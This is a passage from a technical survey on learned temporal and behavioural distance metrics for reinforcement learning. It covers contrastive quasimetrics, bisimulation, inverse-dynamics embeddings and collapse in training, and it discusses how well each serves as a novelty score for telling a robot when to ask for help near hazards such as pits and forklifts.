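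The training method is contrastive learning. From each of many logged states $x_i$, the designer draws a later state $y_i$ from the same run, a random number of steps ahead. A network then learns to pick out the true successor from among the others, by minimising

$$-\sum_i \left[\log \frac{e^{f(x_i,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(x_i,y_j)}} + \log \frac{e^{f(x_i,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(x_j,y_i)}}\right], \qquad f(x,y) = c(y) - d(x,y)$$

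Here $c(y)$ is a second learned function that accounts for how common $y$ is in the log. After training, the designer discards $c$ and keeps $d$. Without $c$, a state could be at a nonzero distance from itself, as random-outcome states are under MICo. Subtracting the self-distance, which removed MICo's guarantee, produces a quasimetric here.

To build the triangle inequality into the network, both groups of researchers use a metric residual network, which computes

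$$d(x,y) = \max_i \max\big(0,\, h_i(x) - h_i(y)\big) + \|g(x) - g(y)\|$$

from two learned embeddings $h$ and $g$. The second term is symmetric and the first is not. If some $h_i$ is 100 in the pit and 0 at the edge, it adds nothing to the distance from edge to pit and 100 to the distance from pit to edge. The network cannot output infinity, so the designer has to treat a very large number as "no way back".

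The triangle inequality lets the network combine runs. Suppose one logged run goes from the first side of the wall to its end, and another goes from the end to the far side, 7 steps each. No run connects the two sides, but the distance between them can be at most 14. In a simple 2D navigation task that required combining runs, Myers and colleagues' agent reached about 80% of goals, against about 50% for the best earlier method. In a larger test, which compared only small networks, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross mazes. On one of the two hardest mazes, the success rate was 74.5%, against 54.1% for contrastive learning without the triangle inequality.

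This built-in property does not make the estimates accurate, however. *NFTR* (2026) notes that a network of this kind satisfies the inequality before any training. If the network wrongly estimates the first leg around the wall at 2 steps, it will also put the two sides at most 9 steps apart.

### Pulling states apart

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, learn the shortest distance without estimating probabilities. Their comparison is with two objects joined by several chains. If one pulls the objects apart, the shortest chain limits how far they can go, so the distance between them is then its length. With each step costing 1, the method solves

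$$\max_d\; \mathbb{E}_{s,g}\big[d(s,g)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(s,s') \le 1 \text{ for every logged step } s \to s'$$

over quasimetrics $d$. The logged steps are the links. Around the wall, 14 links hold the two spots together, and the maximisation stretches them to exactly 14. No link leads out of the pit, so nothing stops the distance from the pit to the log from growing. In practice, the researchers minimise

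$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(d(s,g))\big] + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, d(s,s')-1)^2\big] - \epsilon^2\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ grows when the network breaks the constraint and $\phi$ reduces the pull on pairs that are already far apart. Wang and colleagues prove that the exact version recovers the optimal number of steps if transitions are deterministic and the network can represent every quasimetric.

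One test of the method used a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. Gravity makes this problem strongly asymmetric, since rolling down is easier than driving up. With nine target states, the agent scored 85.6 out of 100, compared with 73.3 for the same method with a symmetric distance.

Several later methods build on this approach. *VLD* (2025) applies it to robot navigation from camera images and needs only consecutive frames, not action labels. It pushes random pairs of states apart up to a maximum distance, so a pit and a very distant room can both end up at that maximum. *ChronoSRL* (2026) instead fits distances directly to measured travel times, which makes a threshold in steps meaningful. It assumes that pairs no run connects are far apart, and adds a separate penalty if the network places them closer than a fixed number of steps.

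Another variant constrains the distance to grow at a constant rate in every direction. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) objects that this assumes the agent can move at the same speed in every direction from every state. Such an agent could retrace any path in the same time, which rules out pits that are easier to fall into than to climb out of.

### What the experiments measured

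Almost all the evidence concerns agents that seek novelty or try to reach goals. Jiang and colleagues built an exploring agent that remembers the states in the current episode and earns a bonus equal to the smallest distance from any of them to the present state. This bonus measures steps from the log, with the episode as the log. On the hardest of eight puzzle mazes with keys, doors and obstacles, the agent came close to the best possible result within 20 million steps, twice as efficiently as the strongest competing method, which counted visits to each state. When the researchers added random noise to the observations, the counting method failed completely because no two states looked the same, while the distance-based bonus kept working.

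Jiang and colleagues also tried a symmetric version of their distance, and it did almost as well. They say this is because most transitions in such environments are more symmetric than not, so a puzzle maze is a poor test of whether direction matters. They also acknowledge that their distance may be infinite where some states cannot lead back to others, and they assume that this doesn't happen. This assumption excludes dangers such as a robot falling into a pit it can't leave.

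Other exploration methods use temporal distance differently. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that sends the agent to goals many steps away. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, drop both the quasimetric and the memory, and reward the agent for entering states with unpredictable futures. A robot in a pit has an entirely predictable future, so their formula gives the pit one of the lowest rewards. This is good for exploration because the agent has no reason to jump in. But a designer who used the same quantity as a novelty score would rank the pit among the most familiar states.

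Two other works deal with irreversibility directly. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) is closest to the problem of deferring. Its agent learns which states are irreversible and receives the same reward in all of them, slightly below the lowest ordinary reward, so actions that lead there look worse than any others. Once the agent enters an irreversible state, every later state in the run is also irreversible, so binary search can find the first one in a run of 1,000 steps with about ten labels.

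*Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates the probability that an agent will return to a state within $K$ steps of leaving it. After each action, the agent records a 1 if it gets back to the state it left within $K$ steps and a 0 otherwise, and the running average of these results is the estimate. This works only if the agent can recognise the same state again and visits it often. The estimate also depends on where the agent chooses to go, because if it never turns back, every action will look irreversible. Neither method can identify a pit before the agent has fallen into one, unless the designer has a simulator or a record of another agent falling.

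### When the way back depends on luck

Randomness affects the distances differently, which matters most for safety. Suppose that a ledge lets the robot return to the log in one step 90% of the time and traps it forever otherwise. The average number of steps back is infinite, because a trapped robot never returns. Under the successor distance at a discount of 0.9, the average of $\gamma^H$ is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, the same as for a certain return in two steps. A robot with a threshold of 5 steps would therefore walk onto the ledge. At a discount of 0.99, the ledge is about 11 steps from the log, so whether the alarm goes off depends on a discount that the designer probably chose for other reasons.

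The successor distance is still a reasonable guide to reward. If rewards are never negative, the ledge keeps at least 81% of the familiar state's value, by the same argument as for the lower bound on value above. But if getting trapped destroys the robot or hurts someone, the reward may not reflect the loss. A designer who cares about this should set a threshold on the probability of return, which is 0.9 here.

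The method of Wang and colleagues can err in the opposite direction. It assumes deterministic transitions, so it treats each logged step as one the agent could repeat at will. Suppose a robot in a different pit climbs out on one attempt in a hundred. If the log contains one lucky escape, the exact constraint puts the pit 1 step from the edge, although getting out takes 100 attempts on average. The successor distance, with a discount factor of 0.9, would put it about 24 steps away.

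### Whose steps the log records

*Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that contrastive learning from a log recovers the distance under the behaviour that produced the log, not the shortest distance. In a corridor 14 steps long with a dead end at one side, a robot that walks straight from the dead end to the exit needs 14 steps. A robot that wanders back and forth at random needs 196 steps on average, and the successor distance for its behaviour is about 55 steps. With a threshold of 20 steps, the dead end and the exit count as near if the logged robot walked straight and far if it wandered.

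Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, correct for this. They start from the contrastive estimate and add two conditions to the triangle inequality. Choosing an action takes no time, so the distance from a state to that state with any action is 0. And the distance after an action has to agree with the average over what follows:

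$$e^{-d((s,a),\,g)} = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(s,a)}\big[e^{-d(s',g)}\big]$$

They prove that repeatedly enforcing all three leads to the optimal distance, even when transitions are random and the logged policy is poor. The proof requires the logged policy to cover every state and every action, and the log of a robot that has been careful not to break things will not have that coverage.

States that are close together look far apart when the log is missing a transition that links them. In the car experiment, Wang and colleagues also computed the best possible plan from the logged transitions alone. It scored 75.9 on the nine targets, against 100 with the full dynamics, because the log lacked some of the shortcuts. Their network scored 85.6, so it must have inferred connections that the log doesn't contain.

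When a state is judged by how many steps it takes to get back to a logged state, a missing link causes a false alarm, which is the safer error. Letting the network infer missing links is riskier. It may correctly infer that an unvisited room has a door like the others, or wrongly infer that an unvisited pit has a way out because every other hollow in the log had one. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) adds that recent methods, which fit the distance over several logged steps at once, can be sensitive to a badly chosen quasimetric assumption.

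### Close in steps, different in what to do

Even an exact step count is little help in judging which action is right. In the jumping game that Agarwal and colleagues used, the take-off point and the spot just before it are one step apart but require different actions.

Step counts also work poorly for changes the robot didn't cause. In the hallway with four changes, the robot cannot repaint walls, dig a hole or summon a forklift, so it cannot get from the logged hallway to any of the changed ones. The exact temporal distance from the log is therefore infinite for all four, and by this measure the harmless paint is as unfamiliar as the hole. A learned distance would give smaller numbers, but they would depend on how the network responds to colours and holes in its images.

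Counting the steps back to a logged state has a similar problem with changes that are permanent but harmless. If the log shows a vase standing in the hallway, a robot that breaks it can never return to those states, so the score is infinite. The owner would want that, and some measures of side effects rest on this idea. But the robot also cannot undo a scuff mark on the floor, so the scuff gets an infinite score too. A clock in the camera's view makes the problem worse, because no later state leads back to an earlier one, and a robot with an exact distance would ask for help before every move.

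## Keeping only what the agent can control

A clock changes regardless of what the robot does, and so do shadows, passers-by and a television in the background. An agent can leave these out of its distance by comparing only the parts of a state that its actions influence. It can learn which parts these are without rewards or a mentor, because its log records the action taken between each state and the next. But the distance would also leave out a forklift that moves on its own, even though the robot needs to avoid it.

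### Guessing the action

An inverse-dynamics model takes two successive states and guesses the action that led from one to the other. An encoder $\phi$ turns each state into an embedding, and a small network then gives a probability to every action. Training adjusts both to minimise

$$-\log p\big(a_t \mid \phi(s_t), \phi(s_{t+1})\big)$$

averaged over the log. If a robot steps left while a television plays behind it, its change of position gives away the action and the picture on the screen does not. The encoder can therefore drop the television without making the guesses worse. An encoder that copied the whole image would guess equally well, so designers often also limit how much the embedding can hold.

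Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used such an embedding to build a curious agent, which earns a bonus for states it fails to predict. In the standard failure case, a curious agent keeps watching a television showing white noise because experience never makes the next frame predictable. Their agent predicts the next embedding instead of the next image, and its bonus is proportional to the squared error of that prediction, so noise that never enters the embedding earns no bonus. With no other reward, the agent crossed a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

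In 2020, Badia and colleagues used this kind of embedding to compute a novelty score for an exploring agent called Never Give Up. The agent stores the embeddings from the current episode and earns a larger bonus the farther its current embedding is from its nearest neighbours in that memory. This is the score $n(s)$ with the episode as the log, except that the agent seeks high scores where a cautious robot would stop.

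Pathak and colleagues divide what changes an agent's view into things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by someone else, and things it neither controls nor is affected by, such as leaves in a breeze. They want an embedding that keeps the first two and ignores the third. But the training only favours features that help to predict the agent's own action, and features of the vehicle often don't.

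### Four changes at distance zero

An inverse model can predict every action in the hallway from an embedding that contains only the robot's position. The shortcut leads to one door and the main path to another, so the positions before and after an action always identify it. Training therefore does not push the embedding to include anything else.

All four new states have the same position as the logged state, so all four are at distance 0. The repainted walls no longer cause a false alarm, but the hazards from the vase, the hole and the forklift are now missed at every threshold.

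The representation omits the forklift and the vase for different reasons. The forklift moves the same way whichever path the robot takes, so seeing it reveals nothing about the action. The vase does depend on the action, because it breaks only if the robot takes the shortcut. But the broken vase is redundant, because the robot's position already shows that it took the shortcut. The hole is redundant too, since a robot that falls in still ends up at the shortcut's door.

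A richer set of actions can make the model represent the vase again, but not the forklift. Suppose the robot can take the shortcut fast or carefully, and only the fast way breaks the vase. Both ways end at the same door, so the model needs information about the vase to infer which one the robot chose. Adding paths or speeds doesn't make the forklift informative as long as it moves independently of the robot.

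### Guessing across several steps

Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, ask for more than a single step. Their method, AC-State, looks at two states that are $k$ steps apart and guesses the first of the $k$ actions:

$$-\log p\big(a_t \mid \phi(s_t), \phi(s_{t+k}), k\big)$$

The encoder maps each state to one of a finite number of codes. Among the encoders that predict best, the method selects the one with the fewest codes.

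This also makes the vase relevant again. After two steps, the robot is in the same position whichever path it took, so its position no longer reveals the first action, but a broken vase does. If the log contains both broken and intact vases, the embedding has to tell them apart. It need not separate a hallway with an intact vase from one without a vase, so the novelty score may not rise until the vase is broken. To get a warning before the vase breaks, the robot would have to predict the result of the shortcut and score that.

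Lamb and colleagues tested AC-State on a real robot arm with nine possible positions, surrounded by a television, flashing lights and people moving about. They recorded 14,000 random moves over six hours and checked how well a separate network predicted the arm's true position from the embedding. The network was right 99.83% of the time with AC-State but 86.75% of the time with one-step guessing, because the one-step embedding had merged the three positions in the middle row.

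*Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information* (Islam, Tomar and colleagues, 2022) applies multi-step guessing to fixed logs of camera images. Its motivating example is a robot on busy streets, which should ignore textures, birds in the sky and people walking in the background. The robot should not ignore a pedestrian who steps into the road, but an embedding trained to guess actions will keep that pedestrian only if doing so helps with the guesses.

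### The formal split, and what it guarantees

The theory behind these methods rests on a model called the exogenous block Markov decision process, which Efroni and colleagues introduced in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021). Each state $s$ consists of a controllable part $x$ and an exogenous part $e$, and the two change independently:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = T(x' \mid x, a)\; T_e(e' \mid e)$$

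The action influences only $x$, and $e$ evolves on its own. The agent sees an image that mixes the two but contains enough information to recover both.

Lamb and colleagues prove that no coarser grouping of states than the true controllable part is consistent with perfect multi-step guesses. Besides the split itself, the proof needs these conditions:

- The controllable part has finitely many values and changes deterministically.
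- The agent can get from any controllable state to any other in at most $D$ steps.
- The policy that collected the data visits every controllable state, tries every action there, and does not react to exogenous features.

As they point out, the condition on $D$ rules out environments where a robot can get permanently stuck or damaged. A pit with no exit or a broken vase that nobody can mend violates it, so the guarantee does not apply where a cautious agent most needs it.

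The forklift in the hallway fits the model exactly. The robot's position is $x$, the forklift is $e$, and neither influences the other's movement, so a perfect method must leave the forklift out of the embedding. Lamb and colleagues say that the controllable part is enough for acting optimally if the reward does not depend on the exogenous part, but here the reward depends on the forklift. If the robot could also wait, waiting would be its best action in front of the forklift, and the embedding would not contain the information needed to choose it.

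If the log comes from a driver who stops for forklifts, the condition on the policy fails, but this may help a novelty score. The robot's position several steps later may not show whether the driver's first action was to wait. A forklift in view makes waiting more likely, so keeping the forklift in the embedding helps predict that action. In the theory this counts as contamination, since Efroni and colleagues show that the two parts of the state may no longer separate when the policy reacts to the exogenous part. The drawback for a novelty score is that the embedding would also keep anything harmless that the driver reacted to.

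### When good guesses merge different places

Lamb and colleagues use a ring of six states to show how one-step guessing fails. The states can be pictured as rooms, with one action for moving clockwise and one for moving anticlockwise. If opposite rooms have the same embedding, the embeddings run A, B, C, A, B, C around the ring. A move from A to B is always clockwise and a move from A to C is always anticlockwise. The embeddings also determine the direction of moves from B and C, so the model guesses every action correctly. But if the log covers three neighbouring rooms, the other three are at distance 0 from it, whatever is in them.

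Looking further ahead does not help in this ring. Every move takes the robot from an odd-numbered room to an even-numbered one or back, so the number of steps determines whether it ends in the same kind of room it started in. Together with the letters, this determines how far around the ring it has gone. Guesses based on the merged embeddings are therefore as good as guesses based on separate ones for every $k$.

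*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) shows that AC-State can fail for any horizon when movements are periodic, as they are here. It also corrects the horizon for other environments. In its example with four states and $D = 3$, the model needs to look 4 steps ahead, more than the $D$ steps that Lamb and colleagues took to be enough. In general, the model may need to look up to $2D^2 + D$ steps ahead. For a building that the robot can cross in 14 steps, that is 406 steps, and a random walker's position 406 steps later gives almost no information about its first move.

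Their method, ACDF, adds a second network that predicts the next embedding from the current embedding and the action. If the encoder merges rooms from which the same action leads to different embeddings, this network must make errors. Levine and colleagues prove that any encoder minimising the two losses together learns a correct encoding of the controllable part of the state.

"Correct" has a technical meaning, however, and a correct embedding can still fail to separate rooms, as the ring shows. Three distinct embeddings for the six rooms still satisfy both losses, because a clockwise move from A always leads to B. The robot alternates between odd and even rooms whatever it does, so the alternation counts as exogenous. Even with the best possible controllable embedding, the robot would still treat a room it has never entered as familiar. If it could also wait in place, the alternation would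 depend on its choices, and a correct embedding would have to separate all six rooms.

### Controllable features are not enough for acting well

In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) call an embedding sufficient for learning the best policy if any two states with the same embedding have the same optimal value for every action. They prove that training an embedding to guess the agent's actions does not ensure this, even if it is also trained to predict the immediate reward.

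The forklift example illustrates both results, because the forklift hallway differs from the logged one in reward only after the robot has chosen a path. An embedding that predicts actions and immediate rewards would have to separate the two kinds of door, but it could merge the two hallways, where the robot still has time to stop.

Rakelly and colleagues tested this in a game where an agent moves a paddle to catch fruit falling from the top of the screen. They trained encoders on 50,000 random transitions, froze them, and let agents learn the game from the embeddings. Agents using the action-guessing encoder learned more slowly and ended with lower scores. A network trained to predict the fruit's position from the embedding made large errors. The paddle's movement is enough to identify the action, so the encoder could ignore the fruit, even though the fruit's position determines where the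 paddle should go.

Predicting the future does better. Rakelly and colleagues prove that an embedding is sufficient for every reward function if, together with the action, it is as informative as possible about the next embedding. Such an embedding keeps a forklift if its movements are at all predictable. It also keeps the wall colour, which is perfectly predictable because it stays the same from one step to the next. A distance in this embedding would therefore be almost generic and would raise the false alarm about the paint again. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no embedding can hold less information and still serve every reward function.

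### Action bisimulation

Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, look for a middle way. They take the bisimulation metric and replace the difference in rewards with the distance between one-step inverse embeddings, here written $\psi$:

$$d(s,s') = (1-c)\,\|\psi(s) - \psi(s')\|_1 + c\;\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[W_d\big(P(s,a), P(s',a)\big)\big]$$

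The average weights all actions equally, and $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Like the original equation, this one has a single solution. It is meant to account for more of the future than one-step guessing does. In a grid with random obstacles, the one-step embedding responded only to obstacles directly beside the agent, while the new one also responded to obstacles farther away. Agents that started from the new embedding learned to navigate faster than agents that started from one-step or multi-step guessing, even though all the pretraining data came from random actions.

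To test it on the hallway, let $\psi$ record the robot's position, with a distance of 1 between any two different positions, and let $c = 0.9$. The table adds two cases. In one, the hole on the shortcut traps the robot permanently. In the other, the forklift parks behind the doors and blocks both.

| New state | Distance from one-step guessing | Action-bisimulation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Repainted walls | 0 | 0 |
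| Vase | 0 | 0 |
| Hole that costs 10 but lets the robot reach the door | 0 | 0 |
| Hole that traps the robot | 0 | 0.45 |
| Forklift that costs 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Forklift that blocks both doors | 0 | 0.81 |

The blocked robot is in its normal position for the first two moments and elsewhere from then on, which gives $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The trapping hole changes the outcome of only one of two actions, so it counts half. With ten paths instead of two, the same hole would add only 0.09, because averaging over actions reduces the effect of a danger that only one action leads to. Taking the maximum over actions, as the bisimulation metric does, would avoid this.

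Action bisimulation therefore detects a hazard that changes where the robot's actions lead, even if the hazard moves by itself. It misses a forklift that damages the robot without changing its path, because the robot's later positions are the same in both hallways. Rudolph and colleagues say their main limitation is the one-step model, which may capture only some of the controllable features. For example, the one-step model drops the vase, and no later term restores it.

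### Dropping the reward without a replacement

Rudolph and colleagues also note that their equation still has a solution if $\psi$ maps every state to zero. That solution puts every pair of states at distance 0, because nothing adds to the distance. A method that drops the reward term without replacing it can have the same problem.

Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, do this. They start from a world model, a network that predicts how the embeddings of camera images change under the agent's actions, and add an encoder that should remove irrelevant detail. It maps two images to embeddings $w$ and $w'$, and training pulls their distance towards

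$$\gamma\,\big\|T(w,a) - T(w',a')\big\|$$

where $T$ predicts the next embedding and $a$ and $a'$ are the recorded actions. Two states are close if they develop in similar ways. Toso and colleagues argue that rewards are not needed for this, and that leaving them out allows the same model to serve new tasks.

The exact version of this distance is 0 for every pair of states, by the argument above. Toso and colleagues know that training can collapse all the embeddings to a single point, and they prevent this with a penalty that keeps the embeddings spread out. They exempt the direction in which the embeddings vary most, because with their image encoders it mostly encodes the background. So the prediction task and this penalty, not the distance, determine which states stay apart. Whether the embeddings keep information about a forklift depends on how much it contributes to their spread.

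Their test resembles the forklift case. In a simulated maze, coloured dots moved about without ever touching the agent. The dots did no visible harm, as the agent reached its goal in 82% of 50 trials with them and 78% without them. A good result on this test means that the embedding can ignore things that move by themselves. The only difference between the dots and a forklift is that the dots are harmless, and a method without rewards can't learn this difference unless the forklift gets in the robot's way.

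Toso and colleagues also bound the difference in planning cost between two states by a multiple of their distance and of the number of steps planned. That cost is the distance to the goal in the embedding, so the bound doesn't account for damage that the embedding leaves out. They also trained a reward predictor alongside the model. Its error fell to almost nothing early on, which they take as a sign that rewards add little in this navigation task. In the hallway example, however, only the reward reflects the forklift.

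### When to rely on it, and what to add

A controllable embedding is a sound basis for a novelty score if harm comes only from the agent's own movements and shows in something the agent controls. An arm that works alone in a locked cage nearly meets these conditions. It can strike its own base or reach a position it has never tried, and both show in its joint angles, while lights and screens outside the cage shouldn't affect the score. The designer should still use multi-step guessing with a forward model, and check that places the robot must not confuse have different embeddings, because an embedding can pass every guessing test and still confuse places, as in the ring of rooms.

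On a street, in a hospital ward or in a warehouse with forklifts, the designer needs a second score for the things the agent can't control, which the first score discards. If the log contains the penalties, a reward-based distance such as the bisimulation metric can provide that score. If there are no rewards, an embedding trained to predict the future can keep track of other moving things, but it also raises false alarms about irrelevant details such as paint. A third option is to apply the policy similarity metric to recordings of people who react to the hazards, because it detects a hazard wherever the hazard changes what those people do.

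The two scores should have separate thresholds, and the robot should ask for help if either is too high. Averaging them would let a low score for a familiar position offset a high score for an unfamiliar forklift. Rakelly and colleagues give the example of a car at a traffic light. The car cannot control the light's colour, and a red light does not physically stop it from moving forward. Representations learned by guessing actions or by action bisimulation can therefore leave out the colour, and the car may drive on.

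## Training the distance without collapse

For a robot that sees through a camera, the designer trains an encoder until distances between embeddings roughly satisfy the equation for a bisimulation or MICo distance on the logged transitions. Training can fail if the encoder gives nearly all states the same embedding, which is called collapse, or if it pushes embeddings apart without limit. If every reward in the log is the same, however, collapse is the correct solution.

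### One training step

The designer repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of transitions from the log and pair them at random. In one pair, state $s$ gave reward $r$ and led to $u$, and state $s'$ gave reward $r'$ and led to $u'$.
2. Map $s$ and $s'$ to embeddings with the encoder $\phi$ and measure the distance $\delta$ between them.
3. Map $u$ and $u'$ with $\bar\phi$, a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Discount the distance between them and add the reward difference to get the target.
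4. Adjust $\phi$ so that the distance between $s$ and $s'$ moves towards the target.
5. Move the copy slightly towards $\phi$.

The loss is

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\delta\big(\phi(s),\phi(s')\big) - |r-r'| - \gamma\,\delta\big(\bar\phi(u),\bar\phi(u')\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

and the copy follows the rule $\bar\phi \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,\bar\phi + \rho\,\phi$. With $\rho = 0.01$, the copy closes about 63% of a gap in 100 updates.

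Training must not adjust the target. In the earlier MICo example, the logged and forklift hallways were 4 apart and the doors behind them were 10 apart, so the target was 9. If training could also change the target, it could reduce the loss just as well by pulling the doors together until they were 4.4 apart, but that would erase much of the difference between a forklift door and an ordinary one.

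Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, use the same kind of copy to train an encoder that ignores visual style. They explain that the copy gives training a stable target and helps prevent collapse. For a behavioural distance, it steadies training but cannot prevent collapse if the solution itself is zero everywhere. The copy is also optional. Luo and colleagues compared the published code of five methods and found a separate copy only in MICo's. Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), a 2021 method, instead blocks training from changing the target.

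### Filling in the formula

The methods differ in how they estimate the reward difference, how they compare next states and how they measure distance between embeddings.

DBC trains a second network to predict the next embedding as a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$. It compares these predictions using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages squared distances and takes the root. For Gaussians with independent coordinates, this has a simple formula, $\sqrt{\|\mu-\mu'\|^2 + \|\sigma-\sigma'\|^2}$. It is never smaller than the ordinary Wasserstein distance, so the error is towards false alarms. For the forklift that is behind the doors 30% of the time, the ordinary distance between the next states is 3 and the 2-Wasserstein distance is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 10^2} \approx 5.5$. A more basic problem is that the equation may no longer have a single solution. Kemertas and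 Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, prove that it has one if both the environment and the policy are deterministic, and otherwise have to assume it.

RAP, a method from 2022, corrects the reward term. Chen and Pan, in *Learning Representations via a Robust Behavioral Metric for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that DBC, like MICo's sampling rule, averages $|r-r'|$ over actions instead of comparing average rewards. Squared differences allow an exact correction:

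$$\big(r^\pi(s)-r^\pi(s')\big)^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[|r-r'|^2\big] - \mathrm{Var}[r] - \mathrm{Var}[r']$$

If the robot picks its path in the logged hallway by coin toss, its reward is 1 or 2. When the hallway is compared with itself, the average squared reward difference is 0.5 and each variance is 0.25, so subtracting both variances gives the correct value of 0. RAP trains a network to estimate the variances and fits $(\delta - \gamma\delta_{\text{next}})^2$ to the corrected square. However, squaring removes the sign of $\delta - \gamma\delta_{\text{next}}$. If the reward difference is 1 and the discounted distance between next states is 9, a distance of 8 gives the same loss as the correct distance of 10.

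RAP also compares average next states instead of sampled ones, so it can miss a hazard. Suppose a forklift behind one hallway is equally likely to stand to the left or right of the doorway, and is harmless in both places. Its average position is the middle of the doorway. Behind a second hallway, the forklift always stands in the middle, and the robot gets a reward of −10. If the state records only the forklift's position, the average next states are identical and the RAP distance is 0, although the values differ by 9. Chen and Pan state that their distance bounds the difference in value, but it doesn't in this example, so the bound needs a further condition, such as deterministic transitions.

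The last method in the table, from *PAMD* (Roh, Bae and Choi, 2026), changes only how embeddings are compared, not the target.

| Method | Reward term | Next-state term | Distance between embeddings | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBC | sampled difference | 2-Wasserstein distance between predicted Gaussians | sum of coordinate differences | Gaussian next embeddings, and an equation with one solution |
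| DBC with capped embeddings | sampled difference | as in DBC, with predictions inside a ball | as in DBC, with limited length | a known range of rewards |
| MICo | sampled difference | distance between sampled next states | squared lengths plus angle | rewards that depend on the state alone |
| SimSR | sampled difference | cosine distance between next embeddings drawn from a learned model | cosine distance | behavioural distances no larger than 2 |
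| RAP | squared difference, corrected for variance | distance between predicted average next embeddings | squared lengths plus angle | Gaussian rewards, and an average next state that represents all the possible ones |
| PAMD | that of the method it extends | that of the method it extends, with a deterministic model for DBC | straight-line distance with weights that depend on the pair | distance 0 from every state to itself |

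### What each embedding distance can represent

The formula for the distance between encodings limits which distances an encoder can produce. Suppose a robot can be in an ordinary hallway or in one of three others, where a forklift reduces its reward after one, two or three steps. If the losses are 10, 11.1 and 12.3, each discounted loss is about 9. Under the on-policy bisimulation metric, each forklift hallway is then about 9 from the ordinary one, but any two forklift hallways are about 18 apart because their losses come at different times.

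No arrangement of points has these straight-line distances. Two points that are 18 apart and both 9 from a third must lie on directly opposite sides of it, and three forklift hallways can't all be opposite one another across the ordinary hallway. If the encoder keeps the forklift hallways 9 from the ordinary one, they can be at most 15.6 apart on average. If it keeps them 18 apart, the ordinary hallway is at least 10.4 from one of them. Measuring distance by adding up absolute coordinate differences, as DBC does, solves this particular problem, because the encoder can give each of the three losses its own coordinate.

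Random outcomes cause a different mismatch. The MICo distance from the 30% forklift hallway to itself is 3.78, while the straight-line distance from any point to itself is 0. Chen and Pan point out that training then pushes the embeddings of nearly identical states apart. The target distance between two photographs of this hallway in different light is 3.78, so the encoder learns to separate them by their lighting, and a change in lighting then raises the score and causes a false alarm.

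MICo avoids this with a formula that allows a positive distance from a state to itself:

$$\delta(x,y) = \tfrac12\big(\|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2\big) + \beta\,\theta(x,y)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the embeddings and $\beta$ its weight. RAP uses nearly the same formula, without the factor ½ and with a weight of only $10^{-5}$ on the angle. The angle can then add at most about 0.00003, and the distance is almost entirely a sum of two squared lengths. For a novelty score this is a serious defect. The nearest logged state is practically always the one with the shortest embedding, whatever the new state is. RAP agents nevertheless did well in their tasks. In a simulated door-opening task with random colours, lighting and camera positions, RAP scored 102 and the next best method 15. A good return is therefore weak evidence that the distance can find neighbours.

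PAMD lets the formula adapt to the pair. A small network reads both embeddings and produces a matrix of weights $G$, and the distance is

$$\delta(x,y) = \sqrt{(x-y)^\top G(x,y)\,(x-y)}$$

The matrix gives every direction a positive weight, and PAMD rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The distance therefore cannot exceed the straight-line distance, apart from a tiny constant, and the network cannot fit a target by increasing all the weights. In the forklift example, the encoder could place the three hallways about 18 from each other and the ordinary one 10.4 from each, and the weights could then reduce 10.4 to 9.

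Roh and colleagues put this distance into a version of DBC with deterministic predictions. Over five runs, a simulated running robot's average score rose from 350 to 524, and a hopping robot's rose from 33 to 181. A designer using PAMD has to compute the novelty score with the trained weights, because training no longer fits the plain distance between embeddings. The formula also doesn't enforce the triangle inequality, so adding distances through an intermediate state does not give a valid bound.

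Roh and colleagues also tested a free network, which can output any number as the distance between two embeddings. It fitted the targets well even with the encoder frozen. PAMD's error levelled off well above zero when the encoder was frozen, and fell as low as the free network's only when the encoder could learn too. In a walking task, the agent with the free network scored much lower than the one with PAMD. The free network had learned to match the targets by itself, so training did little to make the encoder organise the states.

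### The largest possible distance

Let $c_R$ be the weight on rewards, $c_T$ the weight on next states and $D$ the largest distance between any two states. For any pair, the reward term is at most $c_R(R_{\max}-R_{\min})$. The next-state term is at most $c_T D$, because no plan has to move probability farther than $D$. This holds for the farthest pair too, so $D \le c_R(R_{\max}-R_{\min}) + c_T D$, and therefore

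$$D \le \frac{c_R}{1-c_T}\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min})$$

$D$ is finite for the exact metric, as the argument requires. In the hallway, rewards span a range of 12 and the discount is 0.9, so the limit is 120, as in the earlier examples.

If the reward is constant, the right side is 0, so every state is at distance 0 from every other and the novelty score is 0 everywhere. A delivery robot whose log contains a reward of 0 at every step would treat the hole, the forklift and the bottom of a lift shaft as familiar. Neither more data of the same kind nor a larger network would help.

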